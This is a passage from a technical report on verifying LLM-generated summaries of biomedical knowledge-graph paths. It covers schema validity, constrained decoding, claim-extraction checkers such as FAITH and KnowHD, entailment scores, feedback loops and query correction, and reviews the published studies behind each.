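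### What a valid schema proves

Even when the schema fits the data, valid JSON can contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on questions about texts, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4 produced JSON that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right and 46.9% of its answers were right in every field. The scoring was strict enough to mark "United States" wrong where the reference had "American". But some errors were real additions, such as an answer that described a "country music artist" as American without support from the source.

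The choice of format affects how often software can read a model's answer. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) compared three formats on clinical notes. Software could not recover any usable structure from 31 outputs in JSON, 78 in XML and 112 in YAML. Nearly all of these failures were endless repetitions, such as a list that kept repeating "Hepatic dysfunction". A schema without a maximum length permits this, because one more entry is always valid.

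OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer modes that enforce a schema, but *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that each mode supports only part of the JSON Schema language, and that on complex schemas the modes could lower accuracy and the share of valid outputs. A path summary needs only a few fields, so its schema can be simple.

### Closed lists and the 36 possible triples

Suppose a schema has fields for subject, relation and object, and permits only the names in the metformin path. The model can no longer enter LKB1 or mTORC9, but it can still combine the permitted names incorrectly.

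The path has four entities and three relations. With four choices of subject, three of relation and three remaining choices of object, the schema allows 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 triples, only three of which are in the path.

| Type of triple | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the path | 3 | AMPK decreases activity of mTORC1 |
| Right entities and order, wrong relation | 6 | AMPK increases activity of mTORC1 |
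| Neighbours in reverse order | 9 | mTORC1 decreases activity of AMPK |
| Entities that are not neighbours | 18 | metformin decreases activity of mTORC1 |

The schema would accept all 33 wrong triples, including every reversal. It would also accept 12 more, such as "AMPK decreases activity of AMPK", unless the developer found a way to stop the model from choosing the same entity twice. Longer paths allow more wrong triples. A path with k entities and k − 1 different relations allows k(k − 1)² triples between distinct entities, of which k − 1 are correct. With six entities, 5 of the 150 triples are correct.

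A better design numbers the supplied triples and has the model cite a number instead of building a triple. The software then prints the original record beside the model's sentence. If the only permitted numbers are 1, 2 and 3, none of the 33 wrong triples can appear in the structured part. The sentence remains free text, however, and this entry would pass:

```
{"record": 2, "sentence": "mTORC1 suppresses AMPK."}
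```

A model can cite the right record number but reverse the relation in its sentence. It can also attach a correct sentence to the wrong number, or cite record 1 three times. To prevent the repetition, a developer can stop asking the model to choose a number and instead require three fields, "record_1", "record_2" and "record_3", so that it has to write something for every triple. The model can still put the sentence for one triple in another's field, or reverse a relation, so each sentence has to be checked against its record.

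Software could go further and write the sentences itself by filling in the template "[subject] [relation] [object]". This would eliminate reversals by the model, but the sentences would be as tedious to read as the raw path. A developer can still use the model where fluent prose is worth the risk, such as in a short overview above the printed records.

### How constrained decoding works

A schema or closed list in a prompt is only an instruction unless something enforces it. Constrained decoding enforces it while the model writes. At each step, the software finds which tokens the rules allow next, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they sum to 1.

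Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as follows. If P(s) is the model's probability for token s, and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens, then:

P_C(s) = P(s) / Z if the rules permit s, and 0 otherwise

For a whole answer Y, the model's original probability is divided by the product of the Z values at each step:

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

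Z is never greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall as long as the rules permit that answer. The proof also assumes that the prompt and the model's earlier reasoning stay the same.

The required evidence field shows what happens when the rules exclude the correct answer. Suppose that a model filling in this field for the first metformin triple has the following probabilities, and treat each option as one token:

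| Type of evidence | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | 90% | 0% |
| Cell-line study | 6% | 60% |
| Animal study | 3% | 30% |
| Clinical trial | 1% | 10% |

The permitted options have a combined probability of 10%, so the software multiplies the probability of each by ten. The model had assigned most of the probability to the true answer, but that answer wasn't permitted, so the output is a fabrication that now has a high probability. The finished JSON contains no sign of this change.

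A model may not give the correct answer even when the output format permits it. Usman also ran five open models using constrained decoding, with "insufficient evidence" as an allowed value. In about 200 trials, the models never used it or an equivalent blank in the three fields describing people's reactions, but they used it 12 times in a field about how controversial the post was.

Clinical results suggest that restricting a model to permitted labels does little by itself to help it choose the right one. Han and colleagues tested nine models before training them on the task, with and without a schema that restricted labels to a list of 109. For seven of them, enforcing the schema changed the F1 score by between −0.014 and +0.008. The best score without training was 0.337, whereas training raised the eight larger models to between 0.882 and 0.914.

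The other two models write out their reasoning before they answer, and both scored lower when the schema applied to the whole output. One model's score fell from 0.150 to zero. It scored 0.172 when it could reason freely and the schema applied only to the final answer, though this set-up also gave it extra tokens.

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that strict formats made models reason worse, and critics replied that the comparison had used different prompts. Nguyen and colleagues retested this with open models on mathematics and letter puzzles. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained decoding did at least as well as free generation. Reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning in ordinary text, but they attribute this to the prompt and format rather than to blocking tokens. For path summaries, the advice is to let the model reason first if it needs to, and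 then constrain the answer.

### Decoding along the graph

Constrained decoding can also follow the graph itself. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) introduced a method that permits a model to write only paths that exist in a knowledge graph. It works as follows:

1. Software collects paths that start from an entity in the user's question.
2. It splits each path into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, in which paths with the same beginning share a branch.
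3. A special marker opens the path in the model's output.
4. At each step, the software finds the current position in the tree and blocks every token that does not continue a branch.
5. The model chooses among the remaining tokens until the path is complete.
6. A second marker closes the path, and the model can write freely again.

If the tree contains only the metformin path, "metformin increases activity of" can continue only with "AMPK", and the model cannot substitute LKB1 or reverse the relation. In a full graph, AMPK would have many outgoing relations, and the model would choose among them. The method guarantees that the chosen path exists in the graph, but the path may be irrelevant to the question or contain a false record.

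The software also blocks tokens one at a time, which can distort the model's choice between valid options. Suppose the model must pick the most important triple of the metformin path, and starts with "metformin" 60% of the time and "AMPK" 40% of the time. After "metformin", it gives most of the probability to "suppresses mTORC1", which would form a triple that isn't in the path, and only 5% to the valid continuation. After "AMPK", it gives the valid continuation 90%. Without the software, the probabilities of the two triples are therefore 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the AMPK triple is twelve times as likely. With the software, the model has to complete the metformin triple whenever it starts with "metformin", so it picks that triple 60% of the time. A validity check wouldn't reveal the distortion, because both triples are in the path.

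The guarantee ends at the closing marker. Dell'Oro's tests with altered graphs used graph-constrained decoding to select paths, but the separate model that answered from those paths still sometimes relied on its memory. Summaries produced with this method would have the same problem in any prose the model writes after the path.

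## Checking a summary against its source graph

Even with constrained decoding, the finished text needs its own check. The most direct check for a path summary is to convert the text back into triples and compare them with those in the prompt.

### From text back to triples

The check has six steps:

1. Find every entity that the summary names.
2. Map each name to an identifier in the graph, using a list of aliases.
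3. Extract each claim as a triple, with any conditions attached to it.
4. Compare the subject, relation, object and qualifiers with the supplied triples.
5. List the supplied triples that no claim matches.
6. Accept the text, repair it or replace it.

The faulty summary from the start of the report was: "Metformin, acting through LKB1, activates AMPK, which suppresses mTORC1; breast cancer raises mTORC1 activity." A correct extraction gives four claims:

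| Claim in the summary | Closest supplied triple | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin acts through LKB1 | None | Entity not in the path | Delete the phrase |
| Metformin activates AMPK | Metformin increases activity of AMPK | Match | Accept |
| AMPK suppresses mTORC1 | AMPK decreases activity of mTORC1 | Match | Accept |
| Breast cancer raises mTORC1 activity | mTORC1 contributes to breast cancer | Reversed, with the qualifier missing | Replace with the record |

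The repaired text is: "Metformin activates AMPK, which suppresses mTORC1; mTORC1 contributes to breast cancer (text-mined from cell-line studies)."

Software should check the text again after a repair, because cutting words can create a new error. For example, deleting "AMPK, which suppresses" from "Metformin activates AMPK, which suppresses mTORC1" leaves "Metformin activates mTORC1", which is fluent but wrong. Replacing the whole sentence with one filled in from the record is safer, though it reads less smoothly.

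### Where matching and extraction fail

The official symbol for LKB1 is STK11. If a path contained STK11 and the alias list lacked the older name, the software would reject a correct summary that used "LKB1". Looser matching might accept an incorrect summary by treating "mTOR" as a match for mTORC1, although mTOR is a protein that also belongs to a second complex, mTORC2.

Extraction can fail even when every name matches. In the faulty summary, "which" refers to AMPK. A program that linked it to metformin instead would extract "metformin suppresses mTORC1" and raise a false alarm. A language model used as the extractor might make a more harmful mistake. Given the reversed clause about breast cancer, it might output the familiar relation instead, and the check would miss the error.

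Zhou and colleagues tested ways to make extraction more reliable. Asking GPT-4o to go over a text several times mainly helped it find more claims, and asking it to re-examine the claims it had extracted critically helped it avoid wrong ones. GPT-4o was only marginally better than GPT-4o mini, so a cheaper extractor may be good enough.

### Scoring claims by paths in a large graph

Zhou and colleagues built their extractor for FAITH, a system that checks medical answers against UMLS. FAITH maps the entities in each claim to UMLS concepts, finds the shortest path between them, and scores the claim from that path:

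W = S / [Σᵢ e^(100 × PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁) + 1 / u(r_last)]

S is the average similarity in meaning between the claim's relation and the relations on the path. PR(eᵢ) is the PageRank of an intermediate entity, which is high for well-connected entities, and rᵢ₋₁ is the relation leading to that entity. The term u measures how closely a path relation is associated with the claim's relation in the graph. Scores run from −1 to 1, and an answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

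Suppose that S is 0.8 and every u is 1. A direct link scores 0.8. A two-step path through an entity with a PageRank of 0.001 scores 0.8 / (e^0.1 + 1), or about 0.38. A two-step path through a better-connected entity, with a PageRank of 0.01, scores about 0.22. The formula therefore gives higher scores to short paths through specific entities.

Twenty UK clinicians each rated five answers to medical questions, which came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or the official answer key. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with these ratings, compared with 0.081 for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. This is good agreement, but the sample covered only 16 questions, and part of the correlation may come from FAITH distinguishing official answers from those of a weak model. On a separate set of 345 trial summaries, FAITH's correlation with expert judgments was 0.61.

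FAITH was less accurate at locating the errors. Clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer, and FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6% of the flawed answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims. The scores can therefore help direct a reviewer, but they are too imprecise for deleting claims automatically.

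The formula also looks weak at detecting the relation errors that matter most in path summaries. It has no term for the order of subject and object, and UMLS stores many relations under both a name and its inverse, so a path may exist in either direction. Semantic similarity is also a poor guide to whether a relation is positive or negative, because words such as "activates" and "inhibits" appear in similar contexts and often have similar vectors.

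### Support somewhere and support in the path

The claim about LKB1 would probably score well in FAITH, although it has no basis in the supplied path. A curator who wants to know what the database returned for this query needs to compare the summary with only the three supplied triples.

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, by Xiong, Xie and colleagues, shows how much the choice of reference matters. In its benchmark, TruthHypo, models use knowledge from before 2023 to predict how the two biomedical entities in each of 2,024 pairs are related. About a third of the pairs are unrelated, and the related pairs come from later papers. GPT-4o predicted 61.8% of the relations correctly from memory and 67.0% with graph data and abstracts in the prompt.

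The KnowHD checker splits a model's reasoning into single claims and gathers evidence for each. Its evidence from the graph is every triple whose subject and object both appear in the claim. A language model then judges whether the evidence fully supports the claim, and the groundedness score is the share of claims that pass. The table gives the range of scores for GPT-4o mini across three types of relation and four kinds of prompt.

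| Evidence that KnowHD used | Claims judged supported |
|---|---|
| Graph only | 43–58% |
| Abstracts only | 51–79% |
| Both | 73–87% |

If the checker had only the graph, it would flag about half of the claims, including many that it accepts when it also has abstracts. Most of those flags would be false alarms for someone who wants to know whether a claim is true. The same method works for a path summary if the supplied path is the only evidence, and the faulty summary then scores 2/4.

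Groundedness moderately predicted accuracy. On relations between chemicals and genes, GPT-4o mini was right 61.0% of the time overall and 72.8% when more than 80% of its claims had support. When the model had both graph data and abstracts, choosing the best-supported of five answers gave 63.4% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for a single answer and 60.5% for a majority vote. Without outside data, the majority vote did better (61.9% against 59.8%).

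Xiong and colleagues also had two experts compare 54 pairs of free-form hypotheses, each pair containing one well-supported and one poorly supported hypothesis. The experts judged the well-supported one more likely to be true 59.3% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.027 seems to come from treating the pairs as 108 independent choices. Counting each pair once gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the preference could easily be due to chance.

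### Entailment scores for clinical-trial summaries

An entailment model compares texts directly instead of comparing triples. It takes the source as a premise and a sentence of the summary as a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the source supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Such models take little compute and need no alias list, but the test closest to this use, on summaries of database records, had discouraging results.

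Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used 200 completed trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov (146 in oncology, 34 in mental health and 20 in type 2 diabetes). For each trial, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a separate summary for doctors, patients and payers, for a total of 1,800 summaries of 150–200 words. The prompts contained seven fields from the trial's record, with instructions to use no other information and to acknowledge missing data instead of inferring it.

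One annotator scored 51 of the outputs on six criteria, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Four of the averages appear in the text:

| Criterion | Average score (1–3) |
|---|---|
| No unsupported claims | 1.55 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.29 |
| No selective reporting | 2.71 |
| Statistical integrity | 2.73 |

An average of 1.55 means that at least 23 of the 51 outputs received the lowest score for unsupported claims, despite the ban on outside information. This is some of the most relevant evidence that a grounding instruction alone is not enough, because the input was a structured record and one of the models was fairly recent. But the evidence is thin. Only one annotator scored the outputs, so a stricter or more lenient one might have produced a very different figure, and there was no comparison without the ban.

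A small entailment model, DeBERTa-v3-small, scored each sentence of all 1,800 summaries against the trial record. Its average entailment score correlated at 0.304 with the annotator's combined scores, but at −0.058 with the scores for unsupported claims. With 51 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.33 to 0.22, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

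Williams argues that this happens because a plausible addition does not contradict the record and so receives a normal entailment score. In principle, though, a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts should be classed as neutral. The entailment model may have been poorly suited to this task. It gave sentences an average entailment probability of only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on which language model wrote them, so it probably failed to recognise many faithful sentences too. Models of this type are usually trained on pairs of short texts, and a trial record with its results is much longer.

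Its contradiction score is even harder to trust. The strongest correlation in the study was a positive one between this score and the criterion for selective reporting, on which a high score means balanced reporting. Unless the signs were changed somewhere in the analysis, summaries with more apparent contradictions tended to be more balanced. Williams nevertheless takes the correlation as an indication that the contradiction score can detect one-sided summaries.

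Williams also tested whether adding ten related PubMed abstracts to each prompt would help. Williams chose the abstracts by semantic search, using a knowledge graph to raise the rank of those that shared a drug or disease with the trial. The prompt allowed the models to use the abstracts only as background. The average entailment score rose by 0.0125, and the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5 rose by 1.3 percentage points. For eight-sentence summaries, that is about one more sentence above the threshold in every ten summaries.

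Both gains are statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the test treated 1,800 comparisons as independent even though each trial supplied nine of them. More importantly, no person scored the new summaries, and the entailment score does not track unsupported claims. The abstracts could have reduced such claims, or added to them by putting outside facts in the prompt.

### Similarity scores, model judges and people

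Text-similarity measures are worse still at finding reversals. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sentences about a tennis final that differ only in which player won. Seven common measures scored the pair between 0.69 and 1.00, where 1 means identical. The paper's own measure, S3KG, extracts triples from both texts and combines the structure of the two graphs with similarity in meaning. It scored the pair 0.48, just below the cut-off of 0.5.

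That margin is narrow for a complete reversal. Comparing the two triples exactly would have detected the reversal without a cut-off. On a set of such deceptive sentence pairs, S3KG had the best F1 score (0.766), but ROUGE-L, a simple measure of word overlap, had a slightly higher AUC (0.807 against 0.795). S3KG did better on paragraphs about interactions between species, with an F1 of 0.892 against 0.816 for the next best, and worse on financial text, where the extracted triples were poor.

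For the lowest-scoring texts, Arumugam and colleagues sort the differences into mismatched relations, mismatched entities, extra triples and missing triples. These categories are more useful to a developer than a single score. However, their program first sets aside as correct the triples whose sentences have similar vectors. These could include a reversed triple, since the vector-based measures scored the tennis sentences at 0.94 or higher. They also acknowledge that their method cannot match a relation with its inverse, such as "daughter_of" and "mother_of".

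A language model used as a judge can follow an instruction to check direction, but its verdicts need to be tested against people's. The annotator in the study by Singha Roy and colleagues disagreed with many of the model's verdicts. People also disagree with each other. Clinicians in the FAITH study had substantial but far from perfect agreement (kappa of 0.64), and the two experts who compared hypotheses agreed on 80% of pairs.

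The table gives the likely verdict of each method on the faulty metformin summary. These are expectations, and nobody has run this comparison.

| Method | LKB1 | Reversed triple | Missing qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the supplied triples | Finds it | Finds it, if extraction is correct | Finds it, if the record has a qualifier field |
| Search of a large graph | Misses it, because the link is real | May miss it | Does not look for it |
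| Entailment model | Unreliable | Unreliable | Does not look for it |
| Model judge with the path | Probably finds it | Probably finds it | Finds it if the prompt asks |
| Expert with the path | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it if told to look |
| Expert without the path | Likely to accept it | May accept it | Cannot know |

### Links from sentences to records

A system can help the reader judge a summary instead of judging it itself. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o extracted facts about heart failure from a patient's notes and then wrote a summary, with the type and date of each source note listed at the end. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, half of the time with the summary and the full record and half with the record alone.

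| | With the summary | Record alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 9.45 minutes | 10.30 minutes |
| Correct answers | 86.7% | 88.1% |

Neither difference was significant. Physicians who used the summary for more of their answers finished faster, but they chose when to use it, so easier cases or more confident readers could explain their speed.

The physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling to the end to find them. They relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of questions overall, but for only 27.6% of those about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors. Verma and colleagues suggest that readers find it easier to confirm a stated fact than to trust that an unstated one is absent. Links in a path summary have the same limitation, because readers can use them to check only the sentences that the summary includes.

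The study did not count hallucinations or test a version without links, so the effect of links on errors is unknown. Links are easier to add and check in graph summaries because each triple has its own record. Software can attach the links itself, and a reader has one line to check instead of a whole clinical note.

### Rejecting text that software cannot trace

A filter can block a summary before anyone reads it. The bedside system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, described earlier, discards a model-written alert if more than about a tenth of its numbers are missing from the prompt. The system also checks the alert's format. If an alert fails either check, software fills in a fixed template instead.

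In a test on 180 alerts, the checks rejected seven, all wrongly. Three contained the phrase "within the next 12 h", in which the 12 was correct but missing from the list of permitted numbers. The other four mentioned the "white blood cell count", and the word "white" triggered a rule against describing patients' demographics. The developer has since fixed both faults, but the checks have never caught a real error. Their detection rate is unknown because nobody planted errors or had clinicians mark the alerts.

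A filter that checks only numbers can miss wrong words. A bug in the program that prepared the prompt labelled every change in a measurement "rising", even when the measurement was falling, and the filter could not detect the error. The fallback template could also wrongly name a measurement that lowered the patient's risk as a reason for a high score. A template prevents the model from inventing anything, but the code that fills it still needs testing.

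At the same 3.9% false-alarm rate, a filter that checks entity names in path summaries would replace about 35 of 900 correct summaries with template text. This is tolerable if the template is accurate.

An earlier version of the bedside system used web searches to verify generated clinical content. This reportedly cut hallucinations from about 10% to 3%, but responses took three to five times as long. But web searches test whether a claim is true, so they would probably confirm the statement about LKB1.

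### Rewriting until the checker is satisfied

Tyagin, Valipour and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval*, built a feedback loop for a task close to path summarisation. Their system finds a path between two biomedical concepts, gives a model the abstracts behind each step, and asks how the concepts might be connected. In this graph, a step means only that two concepts appeared in the same abstract. The loop then works as follows:

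1. A rule-based program, SemRep, extracts triples from the explanation and maps them to UMLS.
2. A second program, AGATHA, looks for each triple in its own network of biomedical relations.
3. If the triple is not there, AGATHA estimates its plausibility. The triple passes if it ranks in the top 10% among random pairs of similar concepts.
4. For each sentence that fails, the system replaces the abstract most likely to have caused the problem.
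5. The model writes the explanation again, up to five times.

The table shows the share of extracted triples that failed, averaged over explanations for 106 pairs of concepts.

| Model | No abstracts | Abstracts, no loop | Abstracts and loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 1.2% | 4.5% | 2.1% |

The loop more than halved the failure rate for all three models, but AGATHA both guided the rewriting and scored the result. Rewriting text until a checker flags no errors will improve that checker's score, even if it removes only the errors the checker can detect. Independent measures would be more convincing, but the available ones did not improve, and the explanations became slightly less similar to later papers on the same connection.

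The largest model, given no abstracts, had the lowest failure rate. Tyagin and colleagues point out that it may have learned about the connections in training. The result also shows that the score measures agreement with known or plausible biology, so a path summary that added LKB1 from memory would score well. To make a loop suitable for path summaries, a developer would have to replace AGATHA's test with a comparison against the supplied triples.

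### Checking the database query

Some errors arise before the model writes a summary, when the system retrieves the wrong facts. In *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering* (Pusch and Conrad, 2024), a model turned a question into a database query, and a program corrected the query before running it. The program made sure the query returned names, gave each entity the right type and pointed each relation in the right direction.

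In their example, a user asks which drugs people with multiple sclerosis should not take. A model might label multiple sclerosis as a pathway and draw the "contraindication" arrow from the disease to the drug. The program changes the label to "disease" and reverses the arrow, because contraindications in this graph always run from drug to disease.

The same rule could not repair "mTORC1 decreases activity of AMPK", because both entities are of the same general kind and either direction fits the schema. Software can use entity types to correct a direction only when the types differ. For steps between proteins, it has to look up the actual triple.

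Pusch and Conrad tested the system on 50 questions about a part of PrimeKG centred on multiple sclerosis. The table shows for how many questions the query returned the right result with the checking program in use.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, without examples | 47 | 23 |
| Simplified | 34 | 19 |
| Extra reminder about syntax | 45 | 24 |
| Model addressed as an expert | 46 | 26 |
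| User might lose their job over mistakes | 46 | 29 |
| One example | 42 | 32 |
| Several examples | 42 | 35 |
| Several examples and the threat to the user's job | Not tested | 37 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, no change to the prompt improved on the standard version, but adding examples helped Llama 3 considerably. How much the program helped also depended on the model. GPT-4o got 40 of the 50 questions right, but almost none of its queries would have counted without the program, mostly because they returned whole database entries instead of names. GPT-4 Turbo's queries seldom needed it. The test was small, and all of these models are old.

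In this system, a language model turns the query results into prose and nothing checks what it writes, so a sentence can be wrong even when the query is correct.

### Cost, false alarms and shared errors

Comparing triples takes almost no computation once software has extracted them. Extraction and model judges add at least one model call per summary, a feedback loop can require five rewrites, and an expert may need several minutes. It makes sense to run the quick checks on every summary and reserve the slower ones for summaries that fail or that someone intends to act on.

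Even a fairly accurate checker produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 45 of 900 summaries are faulty, and that a checker finds 80% of them but also flags 10% of the good ones. It would flag 36 faulty summaries and about 86 good ones, so roughly seven in ten flags would be wrong. These false alarms do little harm if the software replaces the flagged sentence with a template sentence, but if it deletes the sentence, most deletions will remove correct facts.

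A checker is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose a writer model reverses a relation in 5% of summaries and a checker model misses 20% of those reversals. If their errors are independent, 1% of summaries contain a reversal that the checker misses. If both models learned the same familiar version of the biology, the checker might miss 80% of reversals, which would leave them in 4% of summaries. FAITH is vulnerable to this problem because GPT-4o extracts the claims from all the answers, including its own.

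Using a different model as the checker helps only if the two models' training led to different errors. It is more dependable to show the extractor the summary but not the path, so that it cannot copy the correct direction from the path, and to use ordinary code for the final comparison, so that learned associations about pharmacology cannot affect the result.

Developers can measure a checker's missed errors and false alarms by planting errors in summaries. They could take 200 summaries that people have confirmed as faithful and leave half unchanged. In the other half, they would add a related gene, reverse a step between two proteins or remove a qualifier. The checker's detection rate is the share of altered summaries it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged summaries it flags. Developers should report the detection rate separately for each type of error.
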